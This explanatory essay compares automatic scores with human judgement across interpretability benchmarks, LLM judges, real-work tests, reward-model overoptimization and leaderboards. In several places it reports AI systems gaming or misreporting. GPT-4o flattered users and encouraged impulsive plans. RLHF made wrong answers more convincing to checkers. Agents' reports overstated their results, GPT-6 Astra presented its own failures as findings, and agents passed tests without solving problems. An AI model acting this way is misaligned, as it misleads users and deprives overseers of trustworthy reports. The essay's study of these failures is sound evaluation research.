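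Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human testers' success, far above ChatGPT's 0.36 on the word intrusion task for topics. Claude is a stronger model, and whole passages provide more evidence than single words. The features also ranged from meaningless to obvious, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, as it did for perplexity in speech recognition. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human testers had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69.

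### Better reconstruction and more useful features

Developers of sparse autoencoders have relied on a score much like held-out likelihood. They measure how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs the network's numbers while using a given number of features at a time. One common version, called loss recovered, even uses the language model's own prediction loss:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

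Loss recovered is (H₀ − H*)/(H₀ − H), where H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the original numbers, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 10, loss recovered is 6.8/7, or 97%, even though the model's perplexity has risen by 22%, from about 20.1 to 24.5.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether better reconstruction leads to more useful features. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and scored them in eight ways. Some of the scores measure practical uses. For one, they took a classifier that had wrongly learned to predict profession from gender, removed a few gender-related features, and measured how much of the bias disappeared.

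Good reconstruction did not reliably predict good results on the other scores. The clearest case was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and specific features together. At the usual levels of sparsity, it reconstructed the numbers slightly worse than the best types but came first on five of the eight scores. It was less prone to absorption, where a feature such as "starts with S" works for most words but fails on a few because more specific features respond to those words instead.

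Increasing the number of features had an effect similar to increasing the number of topics in 2009. Going from about 4,000 features to 65,000 improved reconstruction, but for most types it also made absorption worse and the bias harder to remove. Unlike in 2009, the features became easier to interpret, at least according to a language model that wrote and tested explanations of them. Using fewer features at a time often helped interpretability too, while using more improved reconstruction. The results therefore support the claim that the standard score can favour a less useful model, but not the stronger claim that improving the score generally makes models less useful.

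Some of SAEBench's scores have since turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had also worked on SAEBench, examined six of its measures. Scores on two of them, the bias test and the related targeted probe perturbation test, could get worse the longer an autoencoder trained. Matryoshka had come first on both. The audit did not cover absorption, so Matryoshka's advantage on that score is unaffected.

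The remaining measures were better, but they struggled to separate similar autoencoders. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 with one another when the autoencoders were very different, but only 0.08 when they were variations on one design. Reconstruction error separated the autoencoders more clearly than any of these measures, which helps explain why developers keep using it. Held-out likelihood has the same appeal because it is precise even when it measures the wrong thing.

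In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder with good scores has found a network's real features. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Rare features have little effect on the average error, so an autoencoder can miss most of them and still reconstruct the data fairly well.

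The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the researchers instead compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they fixed part of the system at random values or kept it close to those values.

| Score | Normal training | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, judged by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
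| Editing facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are so close that a high score is weak evidence that the features found are the ones the network uses. The small gap doesn't show that normal training achieves nothing, since the partly random versions still learned a good deal because the rest of the system trained as usual. In the least restricted version, a feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

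### What a model knows and what it looks for

A language model is trained on far more text than any person reads, so it may detect a connection that readers would miss. For example, five surnames might look random to most people, but a model could identify them as judges from the same court and easily find the intruder. The topic would then get a high score even though few readers could use it.

Whether this is a fault depends on the readers. For the fungus topic in the 2021 study by Hoyle and colleagues, a language model would probably agree with the raters who knew the words, which is appropriate if the topic model is for biologists. Extra knowledge can also make a label too narrow. If a person labels a topic "baseball" and a model labels it "Major League Baseball", they will disagree about an article on a Japanese team. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that overly specific labels may be one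 reason the language models did less well on some of the Wikipedia tests.

So far there is little sign that this has inflated the scores of features inside language models. Paulo and Belrose mostly found the features easier to interpret than Claude did, and took this as a sign that Claude was not relying on patterns too complicated for people to see. The judge was a 2024 model and the features came from a very small network, so researchers would need to repeat the test with stronger judges and larger networks.

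A judge can also succeed by using a simpler cue than the researcher intended. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an intruder test on features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Each question showed five stretches of protein with certain amino acids highlighted. Claude found the intruder 34.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted scored 36.3%, and it passed 16 of the 17 features that Claude passed.

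Claude may therefore have done little more than match amino acids, although it also saw the proteins' names and notes on their biological functions. The instruction to start with the amino acids probably encouraged this. The limit on response length mattered even more. On 20 features that each responded to a known amino acid, Claude's accuracy was 17% with a limit of 16 tokens and 97% with a limit of 512. A researcher who had used the shorter limit might have concluded that the features were meaningless.

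Some features did respond to more than the amino acid. One responded to the amino acid histidine almost only when it was part of a particular three-part sequence. To test whether a judge can recognise this kind of context, Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same highlighted amino acids as the other examples, so that the judge can't identify the intruder by its amino acid alone.

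## Automatic scores and human judgement of deployed AI systems, 2022 to 2026

Most people use language models as finished assistants, or as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Developers rank these systems by benchmarks, LLM judges and users' votes. Perplexity still matters to the companies that train the models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using it to compare developers' progress and inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss is unaffected by the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and be helpful.

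This second stage can make a large difference to a model's capabilities. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Preference tuning can even worsen a model's perplexity on ordinary text while making its answers more useful, as described earlier. Finished systems therefore need scores other than perplexity, and these can disagree with human judgement too.

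### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model with instructions for grading. A common way to compare two assistants is as follows:

1. Give the judge a question and one answer from each assistant, labelled A and B.
2. Ask which answer is better, usually with some criteria.
3. Swap the labels and ask again. If the judge now prefers the other answer, count a tie.
4. Repeat this for many questions and calculate how often each assistant wins.

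Other judges grade one answer at a time, either on a scale or against a rubric, a list of requirements the answer should meet.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) helped popularize the use of language models as judges with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. When both GPT-4 and a human expert chose a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. Agreement is lower on some harder work, such as the professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which include preparing a quote for a medical equipment customer (Epoch AI, *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*). In 2025 OpenAI reported that its automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of GDPval comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 71%.

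A judge may also not know the right answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges agreed with experts less on questions they could not answer themselves. A weaker judge given a good human-written answer could do better than a stronger judge given a model-written one.

How often an automatic judge agrees with people doesn't show whether it will rank two assistants correctly. Suppose people prefer assistant A's answers to assistant B's 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with them on 80% of comparisons. If the judge is equally likely to err whichever assistant people prefer, A's win rate falls to 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), but A still comes first. If every error favours B, A's win rate falls to 40% and B comes first. Adding more questions would reduce random variation but not this bias, so the wrong ranking would look more certain.

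### Length, order and style

Answer length is one source of systematic error in automatic scores. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured its effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with itself. The model's win rate against its own standard answers was 64.3% when it was asked to be verbose and 22.9% when it was asked to be concise. They then used a regression to estimate the win rates for answers of equal length, which gave 51.6% and 41.9%. The correction could also remove some real differences in quality, because the extra information in a longer answer sometimes makes it better.

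Model judges can also favour an answer because of its position. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. With the default instructions, GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude did so in 24%. Those models are old, but swapping the order is an easy way to check any judge for this bias.

An LLM judge's preference for its own writing is harder to correct. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggested that familiarity might be the cause. Judges rated answers with low perplexity under their own model higher than people did, whether or not that model had written them. Replacing perplexity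 with an LLM judge may therefore still reward predictable text.

### Two hundred short stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human ratings, a language model's ratings and perplexity on the same stories. The study used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts, and 100 that five language models wrote from other prompts, 20 each. A group of 115 people, who didn't know where each story came from, rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, rated them on the same scale, one quality at a time so that one rating would not influence the next.

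| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The judge rated AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model, so it is better described as a preference for AI writing in general. People also gave AI stories slightly higher average ratings on 10 of the 11 qualities, although only two of those differences were significant. For creativity, the gap was about 0.1 points for both people and the judge.

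The judge gave every AI story the top score for creativity, so it could not help anyone choose between them. Its ratings of the human stories varied more but agreed little with people's ratings. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Perplexity was no better at matching human ratings. Across all the stories, its strongest rank correlation with a human rating was −0.23, for how effective the story was. People tended slightly to prefer more predictable text.

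Tutone and colleagues also compared perplexity with the same language model's explicit ratings. Stories with higher perplexity tended to receive lower ratings on all 11 qualities, even surprise, which one might expect to be rated higher when words are harder to predict. The correlation was weak for surprise and creativity, and moderate for originality and novelty.

The two measures concern different kinds of surprise, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. "The doctor was her brother" could overturn a plot even though each word is easy to predict, while a spelling mistake is hard to predict but adds nothing to the plot. Some of the relationship may also come from mixing the two groups of stories. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation between perplexity and the judge's ratings was very weak and positive, though those ratings varied little.

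The human ratings were noisy because each story had only 2.2 of them on average. If two readers' ratings of a story have a correlation of 0.3, for example, even a perfect prediction of a story's true average rating would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the average of two readers' ratings. This much noise could hide a good deal of agreement, but it can't easily explain a correlation of 0.01. Translation may also have made the human and AI stories harder to tell apart. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers who could choose an Italian version, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian read a person's story in an AI model's words.

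### The same index score, 17 points apart

Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid the biases of a judge, but a model that scores well on them may not do ordinary work well. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, tested this with tasks from its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help. Researchers graded the work by the standards they would apply to a colleague's.

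In that round, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each met 65% of the requirements on average.

Epoch tested newer versions in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, with Fable 5.2 scoring a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when people graded the work by hand. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an automatic judge might have missed some of these failures.

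A small set of tasks leaves some doubt about the size of the gap between two models. If the difference in their scores varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks, as in October, would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then probably be real, but it could easily be 10 or 25 on another set of similar tasks.

Which model ranks first may also depend on the work being tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. Epoch's result is good evidence that models with equal index scores can differ greatly in how useful they are to Epoch, but an employer in another field might prefer the other model.

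Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the first round, so an average of 65% does not mean that a model can do two thirds of the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

One serious mistake can spoil a project while hardly affecting its average score. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 85% chance of meeting each, it meets all 20 only 4% of the time. This may help explain how Claude Fable 5 could have the highest average on the AA-Briefcase benchmark but meet every requirement on only 3% of tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Averaging hides the same kind of failure in long documents, where perplexity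 can be good even when a model misses the few words that matter.

The Remote Labor Index avoids this by counting only finished projects. People judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Progress has been rapid, but both figures are much lower than rubric averages because partly successful work gets no credit.

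### Training on a score

A faulty score does more damage when developers use it to train a model. In preference tuning, the score comes from a reward model, which predicts people's choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimizing too heavily for that score.

The researchers needed far more ratings than people could provide, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the results to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimized an assistant's answers for a proxy's score and checked the gold reward as they went.

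The simplest method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues measured how far each had moved the assistant from its starting point by

d = √KL(optimized assistant ‖ original assistant)

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The change in gold reward closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
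- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. They differ between methods and reward models.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. Choosing from 148 answers gives d = 2 and a gold reward of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, the maximum. Choosing from 22,000 gives d = 3, and the gold reward falls to 0.75. The proxy score would still be rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think the extra answers had helped.

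Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from the original assistant had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. The penalty did not produce a higher gold reward at the same distance from the original.

Hoyle and colleagues had suspected this danger in coherence scores, and here the experiment controlled the strength of optimization. The gold reward was itself a model's score, so the experiment shows how a proxy can diverge from the judgements it was trained to imitate, but it can't reveal mistakes that people would make in those judgements.

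In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent the decline by training several reward models and using conservative scores, such as the lowest from any model. This nearly eliminated the problem for best-of-n in a similar artificial setting. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* because reward models trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, which makes even the lowest score too high.

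Developers can also train an assistant directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that assistants trained this way deteriorate in a similar way, sometimes before one full pass through the training data. The problem therefore seems to come from optimizing hard for limited evidence about preferences, with or without a separate reward model.

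### What people reward

Human ratings can mislead even without a proxy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had done well in automatic tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

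OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' approval was therefore part of both the training and the evidence for releasing the model. A test with more of the same kind of users might have confirmed that they liked the answers without showing that the advice was bad for them.

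In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. But the same answers made them more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship.

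People can also mistake confidence for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers with a more assertive tone. Preference tuning can reinforce this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. Tuning made the answers more convincing but not more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

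The time limit matters because someone with an hour to test a program would catch more errors. But paid raters and ordinary users often spend only a few minutes on an answer, so the experiment is a fair test of the ratings developers usually collect.

### Votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model, like the one in the MAUVE study, turns the votes into scores. The site gets fresh questions from real users, and developers can't memorize the answers in advance. However, anyone who chooses to can vote, and nobody checks whether the voters are right.

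The site's researchers found in 2024 that style had a large effect, and length more than any other feature they tested. They corrected for it by adding a term to the model:

log odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + γ · (style of A − style of B)

The length coefficient was about 0.25 for a difference of one standard deviation. At that difference, the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win 56% of the time. Like the length correction for LLM judges, this one assumes that length itself has no value to the reader.

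Developers can also exploit a leaderboard by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, enough to imply a 53% win rate against an equally good rival. Real versions differ in quality, so testing many also helps a developer find a better one. But readers who see only the winner can't tell how much of its lead is luck. The organisation that runs the leaderboard disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way to find the models people prefer.

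The public model may also differ from the one people voted for. Meta's entry in April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

### What carries over from the topic model study

Researchers still need to check an automatic score against human judgements on the models and tasks they care about. GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts in 2023 is weak evidence of how well a current judge can grade a legal brief, just as NPMI's good results on LDA topics did not guarantee good results on neural ones. Chang and colleagues advised developers to test real tasks, but could offer little beyond small reading exercises. Epoch follows this advice more closely by testing models on jobs it needs done.

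In some of this work, however, a direct test is better evidence than a judge's score or a reader's impression. An agent's program can run or crash, and a computer can check a formal proof. Chang and colleagues had to ask people because a topic has no correct interpretation apart from what its readers make of it.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, although the agents' written reports made the results sound better. Someone who graded only the reports might have believed them, but the researchers could measure the gain.

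Direct tests cover only what their designers thought to include. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and an agent can sometimes find a way to pass without solving the problem. Other work has no such test. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in October, the model put too much information in it to communicate clearly, and someone had to look at the graphic to judge that.
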